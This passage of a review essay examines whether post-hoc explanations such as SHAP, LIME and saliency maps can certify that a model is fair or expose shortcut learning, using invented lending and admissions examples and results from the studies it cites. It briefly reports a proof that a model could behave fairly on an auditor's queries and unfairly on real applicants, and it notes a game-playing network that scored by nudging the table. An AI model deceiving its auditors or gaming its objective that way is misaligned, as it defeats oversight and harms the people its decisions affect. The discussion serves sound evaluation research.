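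Suppose a university admits applicants by a test on which members of group B score 10 points lower than equally able members of group A, perhaps because fewer of them can pay for coaching or a second attempt. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, and average 60 in group A and 50 in group B. With a pass mark of 60, the university would admit 50% of group A and 16% of group B. A model that adds 10 points for members of group B admits 50% of each group. If the groups are equally large, the SHAP value of group membership is +5 for everyone in B and −5 for everyone in A. If an auditor required this value to be zero, the unequal admission rates would return. Group membership is a suppressor variable in this model, like age in the blood pressure example.

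The SHAP values are accurate for both models. They show whether the model uses group membership as an input, while the approval rates also depend on how the other features differ between the groups. Some people object to any use of a protected attribute and would call the university's model unfair whatever its approval rates. Deck and colleagues reply that this view assumes differences between groups come from personal choices rather than unequal circumstances.

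Results like the lender's also occur with real data. *FairLint-DL* (2026) reports a test on Adult, a set of US census records often used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Race had a SHAP importance of only 0.010, but the demographic parity ratio for race was 0.564, where 1 means equal rates. *Explainability in machine learning* (Cickovic and Serafino, 2026), a blog post by Bank of England staff, cites the Apple Card. In 2019, women appeared to receive lower credit limits than men with similar profiles, although gender was not an explicit input.

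### Proxies

The postcode is a proxy, a permitted feature that carries information about a protected attribute. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the examples of a name on a résumé, which can reveal gender by itself, and a browsing history, which can reveal it through a combination of visits. Combinations are harder to find because each part may look harmless. There is also no agreed threshold for calling a feature a proxy. According to *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), practitioners often label features as low, medium or high risk, but it is not clear where to draw the lines.

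Removing every proxy may leave too little to predict with. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) could predict a person's sex or race from the other features much better than chance in all four of their datasets, which covered income, law students, hospital patients and criminal defendants. When they kept only the law-school features that shared no information with race, their models predicted the same result for every student. In the hospital data, however, ten features that barely predicted a patient's sex still gave a moderately good prediction of who would die in intensive care.

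### Changing only the protected attribute

Some auditors look for cases in which changing only a person's sex or race changes the decision. This counterfactual test shows whether the model uses the attribute directly, but it is no better than a SHAP value at detecting unequal rates. Changing the attribute alters no decisions in the postcode model. In the university's model, it alters the decision for everyone with a test score between 50 and 60, although the model admits both groups equally often.

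A more demanding test lets the change spread to the features that the attribute affects, as the causal recourse methods did with income and debt. If group membership affects where people live, changing an applicant's group could move her out of the approved zone, and the test would show that the decision about her depended on her group. The auditor would need a causal graph to run this test.

Deck and colleagues also report an objection from Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who doubt that such counterfactuals make sense for attributes like sex. A causal graph might treat a woman's occupation as an effect of her sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that such features are part of what being a woman means in a society, so an analyst can't change her sex and then work out the effect on her occupation as if the two were separate. The simple test has the same problem because it assumes that a man with all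 her other features would be the same applicant in every way that matters.

### A review of 175 articles

Deck and colleagues wanted to know what researchers claim that explanations do for fairness. A database search in September 2022 gave them 1,003 records. They kept 122 articles that made explicit claims about the relationship, then followed citations in both directions until they had 175, all from 2016 or later. Of these, 84 tested methods on data, 76 were conceptual and 29 studied people, with some doing more than one. The reviewers sorted the claims into seven types, according to which explanations

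1. help to achieve fairness in some general sense,
2. let people report whether a model meets a formal fairness criterion,
3. let people find the sources of unfairness,
4. let people reduce unfairness,
5. inform people's judgements of fairness,
6. make people see a model as fairer, and
7. let people apply their own ideas of fairness to a model.

The inference from low weight to fairness belongs to the second claim, about reporting. Deck and colleagues reject it for two reasons, which correspond to the two examples above. Other features can encode the protected attribute, and a model may have to use the attribute to reach equal rates if the groups differ in the feature it relies on. They also doubt that the explanations show how a model reaches its decisions, which many of these articles want to judge. Since the developer usually produces the report, people outside the company depend on what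 the developer chooses to show.

An analyst has to say what would be fair before looking for the sources of unfairness, but Deck and colleagues found that many articles don't. Sonna and Grastien (2025) do so in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*. Their method, which they illustrate with German credit data, identifies the features that act as unjustified proxies in a single decision. It needs a rule that matches people of equal "aptitude" in different groups. In the university example, the rule would match a score of 50 in group B with a score of 60 in group A. This rule has to come from outside the model, and it limits how good the explanation can be.

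Removing a protected attribute to reduce unfairness can make it worse. Several articles propose doing this once LIME shows that the model uses the attribute. The postcode model has no protected attribute to remove, and removing it from the university's model would cut group B's admission rate from 50% to 16%. Deck and colleagues give hate speech detection as another example. Abusive language differs by the group it targets, so a detector that ignores the target may learn mainly the patterns that apply to the majority.

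*FairSHAP* (2025) avoids part of this problem because it uses Shapley values of an unfairness measure to choose which values in the training data to replace. It proves a minimum reduction in that measure, but the measure concerns how individuals are treated, so the proof doesn't guarantee equal rates between groups.

The review shows what researchers claim and where their reasoning fails. It doesn't estimate how often explanations help in practice, and many of its objections depend on which kind of fairness someone wants.

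### Dividing the gap among the features

Instead of explaining a prediction, an analyst can explain the gap between groups. Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for fair machine learning*, showed how to divide it with the Shapley formula. For demographic parity, their definition amounts to averaging each feature's SHAP values within each group and subtracting:

$$\Phi_i = \mathbb{E}[\phi_i \mid A] - \mathbb{E}[\phi_i \mid B], \qquad \sum_i \Phi_i = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid A] - \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid B]$$

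Here $\phi_i$ is the SHAP value of feature $i$ and $f$ is the model's output. A person's SHAP values add up to the model's output for that person minus the population average. That average cancels in the subtraction, so the shares $\Phi_i$ add up to the gap. The results for the two invented models, using marginal SHAP values, are as follows.

| Model and feature | Average SHAP value in A | Average SHAP value in B | Share of the gap |
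|---|---|---|---|
| Lender: postcode | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| Lender: group membership | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| University: test score | 5 | −5 | 10 |
| University: group membership | −5 | 5 | −10 |

The lender's gap of 60 percentage points comes entirely from the postcode. In the university's model, the test puts group B 10 points behind and the correction adds 10 points back, so the shares add up to zero. This breakdown is much more useful than the SHAP value of group membership alone.

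Begley and colleagues tested the method on the Adult dataset, with sex as the protected attribute. They retrained a model with a penalty that removed all direct influence of sex on the output. The original and retrained models made the same prediction for more than 98% of the test cases, and the parity gap fell only from 0.193 to 0.184. Sex's share of the gap dropped to zero, while the shares of marital status and relationship (a person's role in the household, such as husband) rose. An auditor who looked only at the share for sex would therefore have greatly overestimated the improvement.

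They also trained a correction that made the original model fairer. The corrected model is a real counterpart to the university's, since it relied on sex and relationship to offset the effects of marital status and the other features almost exactly.

The method guarantees only that the shares add up to the gap in average output between the two groups, so moving credit from one feature to another cannot hide that gap. But anyone can calculate the gap without an explanation, by subtracting one group's average output from the other's. The explanation adds only the division into shares, which has all the difficulties that SHAP has with correlated features. The gap in average output can also differ from the gap in decisions if the lender approves everyone above a threshold. To explain the gap in decisions, the analyst has to apply the formula to the decisions themselves.

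Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, add a test of whether a feature's contribution differs significantly between groups. They calculate each group's contribution to an outcome such as the approval rate, then divide it among the features. The results can help in choosing a remedy. If income raises approval for both men and women, but more for men, reducing its role narrows the gap but lowers approval for both groups. If marital status raises approval for men and lowers it for women, reducing its role narrows the gap and raises approval for women.

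Begley and colleagues found that marital status contributed heavily to the gap favouring men in their model. On the same census data, most versions of another study's method found that marital status penalised men, while age and weekly hours penalised women. The two studies used different models and different ways of removing a feature, so they may both be right about what they calculated. But a company asking whether marital status disadvantaged women would get conflicting answers.

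Correlated features also make it difficult to identify a proxy by its importance. Cickovic and Serafino simulated 50,000 cases with 50 features, trained four kinds of model and ranked the features with four methods, including SHAP and LIME. When the features were independent, the rankings almost perfectly matched the true ones. When they were correlated (median correlation about 0.20), the median rank agreement over 500 runs was typically between 0.3 and 0.8, and agreement was negative in some runs. They took the true ranking from the equation that generated the data, so some of the mismatch may come from what the models learned rather than from the explanations.

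*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes how this could affect an audit. Postcode might be the third most important feature in one model, and an auditor might report proxy discrimination. Retraining with a different random seed could move postcode to eighth place and income, which predicts about as well, to third. The proposed remedy is to train many models and average their explanations. This gives a more stable result about the training procedure, but applicants receive decisions from one model, which may rely on postcode more than the others do.

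### Comparing explanations between groups

Another approach tests whether a model's explanations differ between groups. Hickey, Di Stefano and Vasileiou (2020), in *Fairness by Explicability and Adversarial SHAP Learning*, imagine an outside auditor who fits her own model to a lender's scores, using group membership and perhaps other features. They call the lender's model "explicably fair" if the average SHAP value of group membership in the auditor's model is the same for both groups. They concede that this does not guarantee statistical fairness.

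The result depends on which inputs the auditor includes. If she fits a linear model with group membership as its only input, the difference in SHAP values equals the difference in the groups' average scores, so she would detect the postcode model's full gap of 0.6. If she adds the postcode, it explains every decision, group membership gets a SHAP value of zero, and the model passes the audit. Hickey and colleagues used the version with only group membership to penalise differences in SHAP values during training, which in effect penalises the gap in average scores. They report fairer models on simulated, census and commercial credit data.

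An analyst can also compare the SHAP values in the lender's model between groups, one feature at a time. The thesis *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proves that having the same distribution of SHAP values in each group for every feature is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's outputs to be independent of the group. The university's model shows that it isn't necessary, because the final scores have the same distribution in both groups even though the SHAP values differ.

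A feature's SHAP values can have the same distribution in two groups even when the model's decisions favor one of them. For example, a model adds two features, each of which is 1 or −1 with equal probability in both groups. The two features always match in group A and never match in group B. Each feature's SHAP value equals the feature's value, so its distribution is the same in both groups. But the model's output is 2 or −2 in group A and always 0 in group B. If a lender approves outputs of at least 1, it approves half of group A and nobody in group B. The average output is 0 in both groups, so dividing the gap in average scores among the features would not reveal the difference in approvals either.

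*Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) solves this by testing all the SHAP values together. The procedure is:

1. Train the model without the protected attribute and calculate SHAP values for people who were not in the training data.
2. Train a second model, the "inspector", to predict each person's group from her SHAP values.
3. Measure on new people whether the inspector does better than chance.

If the full set of SHAP values is independent of the group, their sum, which determines the output, is too. Passing would therefore imply demographic parity if the inspector could detect any difference between the groups, but a real inspector may be too weak to find one. In the example with two features, a linear inspector would do no better than chance, even though a decision tree could tell the groups apart perfectly.

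Ferrara argues in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) that this test can expose unequal treatment even when the groups' rates are equal. A model might favour a group through one feature and penalise it through another, so the effects cancel. But failing the test doesn't show that the model applies different rules to different groups. The lender from the earlier sections uses one formula for everyone, yet if one group earns less, the inspector can recognise its members by their SHAP values for income.

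| Calculation | What a favourable result establishes |
|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP value of the protected attribute is zero for everyone | Little about group rates, and usually that the model doesn't use the attribute directly |
| Shares of the gap add up to zero | Equal average outputs, but not necessarily equal decision rates |
| Each feature's SHAP values have the same distribution in both groups | Equal average outputs, but not necessarily equal decision rates |
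| All SHAP values together are independent of the group | Demographic parity |

### How the encoding changes the result

An attribution also depends on how the analyst represents the feature. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Ann, a rejected loan applicant who is 30 in a dataset where the others are 40 or 50. Her age is unusual, so it gets a large SHAP value. If the analyst replaces exact ages with "under 50" and "50 and over", Ann is in the same category as most of the others, and her age appears to matter much less.

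They found the same effect in census data on 46,144 people in Virginia. For one person, age was the most important feature in the explanation of a model that predicted income. When they grouped ages into 12 equal intervals for the explanation and left the model unchanged, age dropped to fifth place. The figure shows its weight falling from 0.99 to 0.37, although the text gives the original weight as −0.59.

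In another experiment, they trained a new model for each way of grouping ages. Age moved by as many as 20 places in the importance ranking for some people, and it often dropped three to five places where it had been the most important feature. These larger shifts are weaker evidence against SHAP, because a model that sees only broad age bands has less information about age and may really rely on it less. The number of places also depends on the encoding, which turned the eight original features into many more by giving each category its own column.

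The results for race are more worrying for an audit. In data on public health insurance, putting White and Black people in one category brought the importance of race close to zero in the explanations of an unchanged model. At least 98% of the explanations still added up to the model's decision, so this common check would not have revealed the problem. The model's approval rates don't depend on how anyone encodes race for the explanation, as long as the auditor calculates them for the original groups.

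### Unequal explanation quality

Explanations can also be less accurate for some groups than for others. Balagopalan and colleagues measured fidelity, which is how often a simple model built to imitate a complex one gives the same prediction. They explained two kinds of model on each of four datasets, and with LIME, fidelity for the worst-served group was between 0.1 and 21.4 percentage points below the overall average. The largest shortfall was for a neural network that predicted which law students would pass the bar exam. On the Adult dataset, fidelity for a neural network differed by 20.6 points between women and men. The group with the lowest fidelity was not always the minority.

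SHAP had no such differences when it used all the features, because its values always add up to the model's output. Differences appeared when the researchers used fewer features to make the explanations easier to read.

Unequal fidelity matters to someone who wants to judge a model's fairness from a simple imitation of it. Let $B(x)$ be the complex model's prediction and $E(x) = B(x) + \varepsilon(x)$ the imitation's. Averaging within each group and subtracting gives

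$$\text{gap}(E) - \text{gap}(B) = \bar\varepsilon_1 - \bar\varepsilon_2$$

where $\bar\varepsilon_1$ and $\bar\varepsilon_2$ are the average errors in the two groups. Suppose a model approves 80% of one group and 60% of the other. If the imitation is right on average about the first group but approves 70% of the second, it shows a gap of 10 points instead of 20. Errors in opposite directions cancel in this formula, so an imitation can show the right gap and still be wrong about many individuals.

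Balagopalan and colleagues reduced some of the differences. A version of LIME that gave more weight to cases it had initially got wrong did better on three of the four datasets with neural networks. Balancing the groups in the data used to train decision trees that imitate the model didn't help consistently. Making the complex model fairer usually reduced the differences but did not remove them.

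Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, survey more than 300 publications on such problems. They define explanations as fair if people with the same task-relevant features get the same distribution of explanations, whichever group they belong to:

$$P(E(X) \mid X_{\text{rel}} = x, A = a) = P(E(X) \mid X_{\text{rel}} = x, A = b)$$

In this formula, $E(X)$ is the explanation, $X_{\text{rel}}$ the task-relevant features and $A$ the protected attribute. The definition excludes proxies from the relevant features, so someone has to decide what counts as a proxy. The postcode model passes if postcode is relevant to repaying a loan, because everyone in the same zone gets the same explanation, but it fails if postcode is only a proxy.

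They also argue that no method that only queries a model can certify fair explanations. Their proof uses a model that behaves fairly on the auditor's queries and unfairly on real applicants. This rules out a guarantee against deliberate deception, but it doesn't show how often an audit would go wrong when nobody is trying to deceive the auditor. They cite Begley and colleagues as showing that explanations are less faithful for minority patients, but that paper's experiments used census and reoffending data to study unfair decisions. Balagopalan and colleagues' measurements are much better evidence that the quality of explanations differs between groups.

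### What explanations add to measuring outcomes

An auditor who has the decisions and knows each person's group can compare approval rates between groups. This would reveal the postcode model's gap without any assumptions about correlated features. If she also knows who later repaid, she can compare error rates. She still has to choose a criterion because, as Amri-Jouidel and colleagues note, equal approval rates, equal error rates and equal reliability of predictions cannot generally all hold at once.

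Approval rates don't show where a gap comes from, but an auditor can often learn this, too, without an explanation method. In the postcode example, she could compare the groups separately inside and outside the zone. The lender approves everyone inside it and nobody outside it, so the gap disappears in both comparisons, and the postcode accounts for all of it. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) generalizes this idea by comparing predictions for pairs of clients from different groups and showing how the difference varies with, for example, their monthly incomes.

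With dozens of features, there are soon too few similar people to make such comparisons. Attributing the gap to individual features can then suggest which ones to examine first, and it can reveal effects that cancel out, as in the university's model. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025), some methods of highlighting words also helped people detect bias in hate-speech classifiers.

Ferrara warns that standard fairness measures often flag random noise as discrimination when an auditor looks at small groups, such as older women of one ethnicity. Average SHAP values for such small groups are also subject to chance.

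An auditor can check whether a suggested feature accounts for a gap by retraining the model without that feature's influence and measuring the gap again. In Begley and colleagues' census model, removing the influence of sex closed less than 5% of the gap.

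## Whether explanations uncover shortcuts nobody suspected

An auditor looking for discrimination usually knows which attribute to check, but a developer looking for a spurious signal may not know what to look for. The signal could be snow in a photograph, a hospital's label on an X-ray or a faint blur. Supporters of post-hoc explanations cite several cases in which an explanation exposed such a shortcut, but the investigators knew much more beforehand in some cases than in others.

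### The best-known successes

Ribeiro and colleagues had planted the snow shortcut in their wolf classifier. The students who examined it had a good hint, because its only two mistakes in ten photographs were a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. Nearly half of the students named snow before they saw any explanation. They had other guesses too, and the explanations helped them settle on the right one.

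Another of their experiments comes closer to testing whether explanations reveal an unsuspected signal. Their newsgroup classifier, which relied on words from message headers, was only 57% accurate on web pages about Christianity and atheism. They showed its LIME explanations to crowd workers, who knew nothing about the web pages, and asked which words the classifier should stop using. After three rounds, in which the workers deleted about 200 words, the retrained classifiers did better on the web pages. But a header word such as "Posting" is easy to recognize as unrelated to religion.

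Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, found a shortcut that nobody had planted. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues.) They compared a deep network with an older type of image classifier, using LRP heatmaps of the pixels behind each prediction. Both models were highly accurate on a standard set of 9,963 photographs. For some pictures of horses, the network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the older model's highlighted the lower left corner, where a tag gave the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed the pattern.

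To confirm the finding, the researchers cut the tag out of horse pictures. This considerably weakened the older model's prediction but barely changed the network's. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older model's prediction changed from "car" to "horse". The heatmaps also helped them find an odd strategy in a network that played a pinball video game. The network scored endlessly by nudging the table and never used the flippers.

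In the third case, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020) suspected a shortcut before they looked at any explanation, because they had noticed that other researchers took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and X-rays of other patients from another. They built a similar dataset, with 408 positive images from publications and websites and 112,120 negative images from one American hospital. Any systematic difference between the sources would predict the label. A network trained on this dataset lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Performance also dropped for simpler models, and when DeGrave and colleagues counted patients as positive only if their X-rays showed signs of COVID-19.

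They then used saliency maps to find out what the network relied on. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also the letters marking the left or right side of the body, arrows, and the edges of the image. They also trained another network to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. It altered the lungs, but also the letters and the edges of the image.

As a final check, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four had a larger effect on the negative image, and none did on the positive one.

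Starting from a general suspicion, the researchers used the explanations to find specific features they could test. DeGrave and colleagues also argue that tests on outside data are not enough, because some shortcuts work there too. For example, patients' shoulder position differed between positive and negative images in both datasets.

### Planted signals

These successes can't show how often explanations miss a shortcut, since the missed ones remain unknown. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, studied this by planting shortcuts. They trained networks to estimate children's age group from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. For each task, they added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

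To check that a network had learned the shortcut, they took images without the signal that the network did not assign to the altered class, added the signal and counted how many predictions changed to that class. If $f$ is the network, $j$ the altered class, $x$ an image and $\tilde{x}$ the same image with the signal, the spurious score is

$$\Pr\bigl(f(\tilde{x}) = j \mid f(x) \neq j\bigr)$$

A network counted as spurious if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and signal.

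Adebayo and colleagues compared the two kinds of network using four attribution methods: the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. Guided Backpropagation is a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. They scored how similar two heatmaps looked, counting 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The results for the hand X-rays with the tag were as follows.

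| Heatmaps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network on tagged images, and a map of the tag alone (known signal) | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Spurious and normal networks on untagged images (unknown signal) | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Spurious and normal networks on tagged images (false alarm) | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
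| Normal network on tagged images, and a map of the tag alone (false alarm) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The first row shows that heatmaps tend to highlight the tag when an image contains it and the network relies on it. But the last row shows that the methods also highlighted the tag for networks that hardly used it, as they did with the watermark in Clark and colleagues' experiment. A developer who sees a highlighted tag therefore can't conclude that the network relies on it. For the blurred background, the values corresponding to the first row were only 0.13 to 0.21, so the methods failed even when the researchers knew what to look for.

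The second row represents a developer who has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps would not alert her, because the two networks produce heatmaps that are too similar. Their numbers support this for Guided Backpropagation, but the other three methods scored 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak similarity on the paper's own scale, so their heatmaps differed noticeably between the two networks. That difference would still be little help to a developer with only one network, since she would have nothing to compare it with. Two normal networks might also differ by as much, and the table doesn't include that comparison.

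TCAV, which tests for a concept chosen by the analyst, detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur when the researchers tested for each. It gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. When the researchers tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, the results did not differ significantly between spurious and normal networks. They also tried a method that finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, but it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

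### The blinded study

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to judge a dog breed classifier. They told one randomly chosen group, but not the other, about possible spurious signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, the most influential training examples or, in the AI-only control, just the predictions. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

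| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| AI-only control | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the participants who knew about the possible spurious signals and saw TCAV scores rejected the model that relied on one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective for people who had not been told about these signals.

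This conclusion is a little too negative. Among people who had not been told, the median rating for the spurious model was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds, and the paper marks all three differences as statistically significant. Influential examples lowered the rating of the normal model just as much, so they may only have made people more cautious in general. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the normal model kept its rating of 4, so these explanations seem to have raised some doubt about the spurious model in particular, though a median of 3 is not a clear warning.

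### Why it helps to know the signal

All three kinds of explanation require the developer to make a choice that is much easier if she already suspects the signal. A heatmap can highlight a tag only if she picks an image that has one and asks for an explanation of the class associated with the tag. To use TCAV, she has to collect example images of the tag. Influence functions lead her to tagged training images if she starts from a tagged test image.

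She might also come across the signal by chance. If a fifth of horse pictures carry a source tag and she looks at ten, she has an 89% chance of seeing at least one tag. If only 1% of images carry the signal, she has about a 10% chance of seeing it in ten random images and would need to look at about 300 to raise that to 95%. The comparison of untagged images is therefore a worst case. In Adebayo and colleagues' training data, every X-ray in the altered class had the tag, so a developer who inspected those images would have seen it repeatedly.

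Once she suspects the tag, she can test it without an explanation by pasting it onto other images and counting how many predictions change. Adebayo and colleagues did this to establish which networks relied on spurious signals, and Lapuschkin and colleagues ran a similar test with the Ferrari. The explanation is mainly useful before this test, as a source of ideas about what to paste.

Shortcuts are easier to suspect in tabular data than in images. Each column in a table usually has a name, so a feature such as a patient's ID number is easy to question. An image feature such as a blurred background isn't labelled, so a heatmap that highlights it may not seem to show anything in particular.

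### Explainer Divergence Scores

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information about unknown signals than Adebayo and colleagues' measures suggest. They showed that the similarity scores are hard to interpret. On simple drawings of shapes, an ideal artificial heatmap scored 1.000 on the known-signal measure, but a heatmap of pure noise scored 0.965. Scores for different kinds of explanation also have different units, so a heatmap's score can't be compared with the score for a list of training examples.

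Their alternative replaces the human user with a classifier:

1. Train 100 networks on images with a planted signal and 100 on clean images.
2. Generate explanations from 70 networks of each kind, and train a classifier to recognise from a single explanation which kind of network it came from.
3. Measure the classifier's accuracy on explanations of new images by the remaining 30 networks of each kind.

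An accuracy of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The idea comes from information theory. If the classifier is as good as possible, its average loss in bits is

$$\ell = 1 - D_{JS}$$

where $D_{JS}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far the explanations of the two kinds of network differ. It is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. In practice, the trained classifiers were often not good enough for this formula to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues used accuracy instead.

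The researchers planted a small square, a stripe or random noise in images of computer-generated shapes from two datasets, dSprites and 3dshapes. Integrated Gradients produced the heatmaps, and the other methods listed influential training examples or extracted concepts from the network's activations. In the table, "unaffected images" are images from the other classes that didn't contain the planted signal.

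| Signal and explanation | dSprites, all images | dSprites, unaffected images | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, unaffected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square: heatmap | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Square: training examples | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Square: concepts | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Stripe: heatmap | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe: training examples | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
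| Stripe: concepts | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Noise: heatmap | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Noise: training examples | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Noise: concepts | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

All the scores were above 0.5, even for unaffected images. No method was best on every dataset. Training examples did best on dSprites, and heatmaps were nearly perfect on 3dshapes.

A person probably could not use this information. Cardozo and colleagues say that the heatmaps of unaffected 3dshapes images contain no obvious sign a human could recognise. If heatmaps behaved as people expect, they would highlight the shape whenever the signal is absent and irrelevant, and would look the same for both kinds of network. With artificial heatmaps of this sort, the classifier's accuracy on unaffected images was 0.49. It must therefore have used subtle differences in the real heatmaps that are unrelated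 to how people read them.

The classifier also had an advantage over a developer, because it had learned from labelled explanations of 140 networks. Anyone who can produce those networks already knows what the signal is. Each classifier was tested on the same signal it was trained on, so the scores don't show whether it could recognise a new one. A classifier that learned from many planted signals and could then detect unfamiliar ones would be much more practical.

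The two papers are compatible because Adebayo and colleagues mostly studied what a person would notice in an explanation, while Cardozo and colleagues measured what a trained classifier could extract from it.

### Clustering many explanations

Lapuschkin and colleagues developed SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis) because a person can inspect only a limited number of heatmaps. It computes a heatmap for every image in a class and groups the similar ones, so that an analyst can look at each group instead of each image. For the older model's horse pictures, SpRAy found four groups. The heatmaps highlighted a horse and rider in one group, and hurdles and other riding equipment in another. In the other two, they highlighted the source tag, with one group for upright pictures and one for wide pictures.

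SpRAy also revealed a shortcut in the deep network, even though that network had seemed sound in the horse example. The network needed square images, so the researchers had padded the edges of those that weren't square. The padding on aeroplane images was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. They confirmed it by changing the padding, which strongly affected the network's output. This is probably the best evidence that explanations can uncover shortcuts that even people looking for them don't suspect.

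A more recent test of SpRAy was less favourable. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) used small image datasets in which a spurious signal almost always accompanied one class. They tried SpRAy as a substitute for labelling by hand which images contained the signal, information that several methods for correcting a network need. SpRAy performed poorly when the features were complex and when very few images departed from the usual pairing of signal and class.

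Delzer and Bender found that correction methods based on explanations generally worked better than the others they tested. The most consistent, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, adds counterfactual images to the training data and doesn't need the labels. But the researchers had planted the shortcuts themselves, and discovering an unknown shortcut is a different task from correcting a known one.

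An analyst who groups heatmaps still has to work out what each group has in common. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, automate part of this step for sound recordings. They extract the segments that explain a classifier's decisions, have several AI models describe each segment in words and use a language model to find recurring concepts. A person then reads the list and decides which concepts are suspicious. If a classifier of dog barks kept relying on traffic noise, the word "traffic" would be easier to question than a bright patch on a heatmap. The descriptions can help only if the AI models detect the relevant sound.

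### Hiding parts of the image

Several simpler checks don't need an explanation method. They differ in what the analyst has to know beforehand.

| Check | What the analyst needs | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Add or remove a signal | A suspected signal | Any signal she doesn't suspect |
| Hide the relevant part of the image | Knowledge of which part is relevant | Shortcuts within that part |
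| Compare errors between subgroups | A suspected signal, and cases where it contradicts the label | Any signal she doesn't suspect |
| Test on data from another source | Labelled data from that source | Shortcuts that also work there |

Hiding the relevant part of an image is an attractive way to look for unknown shortcuts. A doctor knows where the disease should be visible, so she can hide that area even if she doesn't know what the network is wrongly using.

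Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, applied this check to 93,203 chest X-rays with five possible conditions. They trained networks on the full images, on images with the lungs hidden and on images showing only the lungs. They scored each network by its AUC, which measures how well it separates patients with and without a condition, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When a rectangle covered the lungs in both training and testing, the lowest AUC for any condition was still 0.74, for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray reached 0.60 for pneumonia.

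A network trained on full images also did better when the researchers hid the lungs than when they hid everything else. Some signs of disease lie outside the lungs' exact outline, so the researchers asked a radiology resident to look at masked images. The resident found two of the 35 cases with the lungs hidden, so the networks were probably not relying only on signs that doctors recognise.

The researchers also applied SHAP, which sometimes highlighted a pacemaker when a network diagnosed an enlarged heart. Masking couldn't have shown this. Pacemakers are more common in such patients but don't enlarge the heart, and a doctor can easily understand the shortcut. In images without the lungs, however, SHAP highlighted areas near the edge for no apparent reason. Sourget and colleagues add that a local explanation may never reveal a shortcut such as the noise of a particular scanner, which is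 spread over the whole image.

Their second experiment shows how a network can pass the masking check and still have a problem. They trained networks to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, in 1,345 photographs of the retina. Doctors look for it in the proportions of the optic disc. The AUC was only 0.58 with the disc hidden and 0.78 with only the disc visible, which is the desired result. But when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area in only the glaucoma images, the AUC of the disc-only network rose to 1.0. The network had apparently learned to use the size of the disc, which by itself is not a sign of glaucoma. A SHAP heatmap that highlights the disc doesn't show whether the network used its size or its proportions. The masks may have made size unusually easy to see, though, so a network trained on full photographs might rely on it less.

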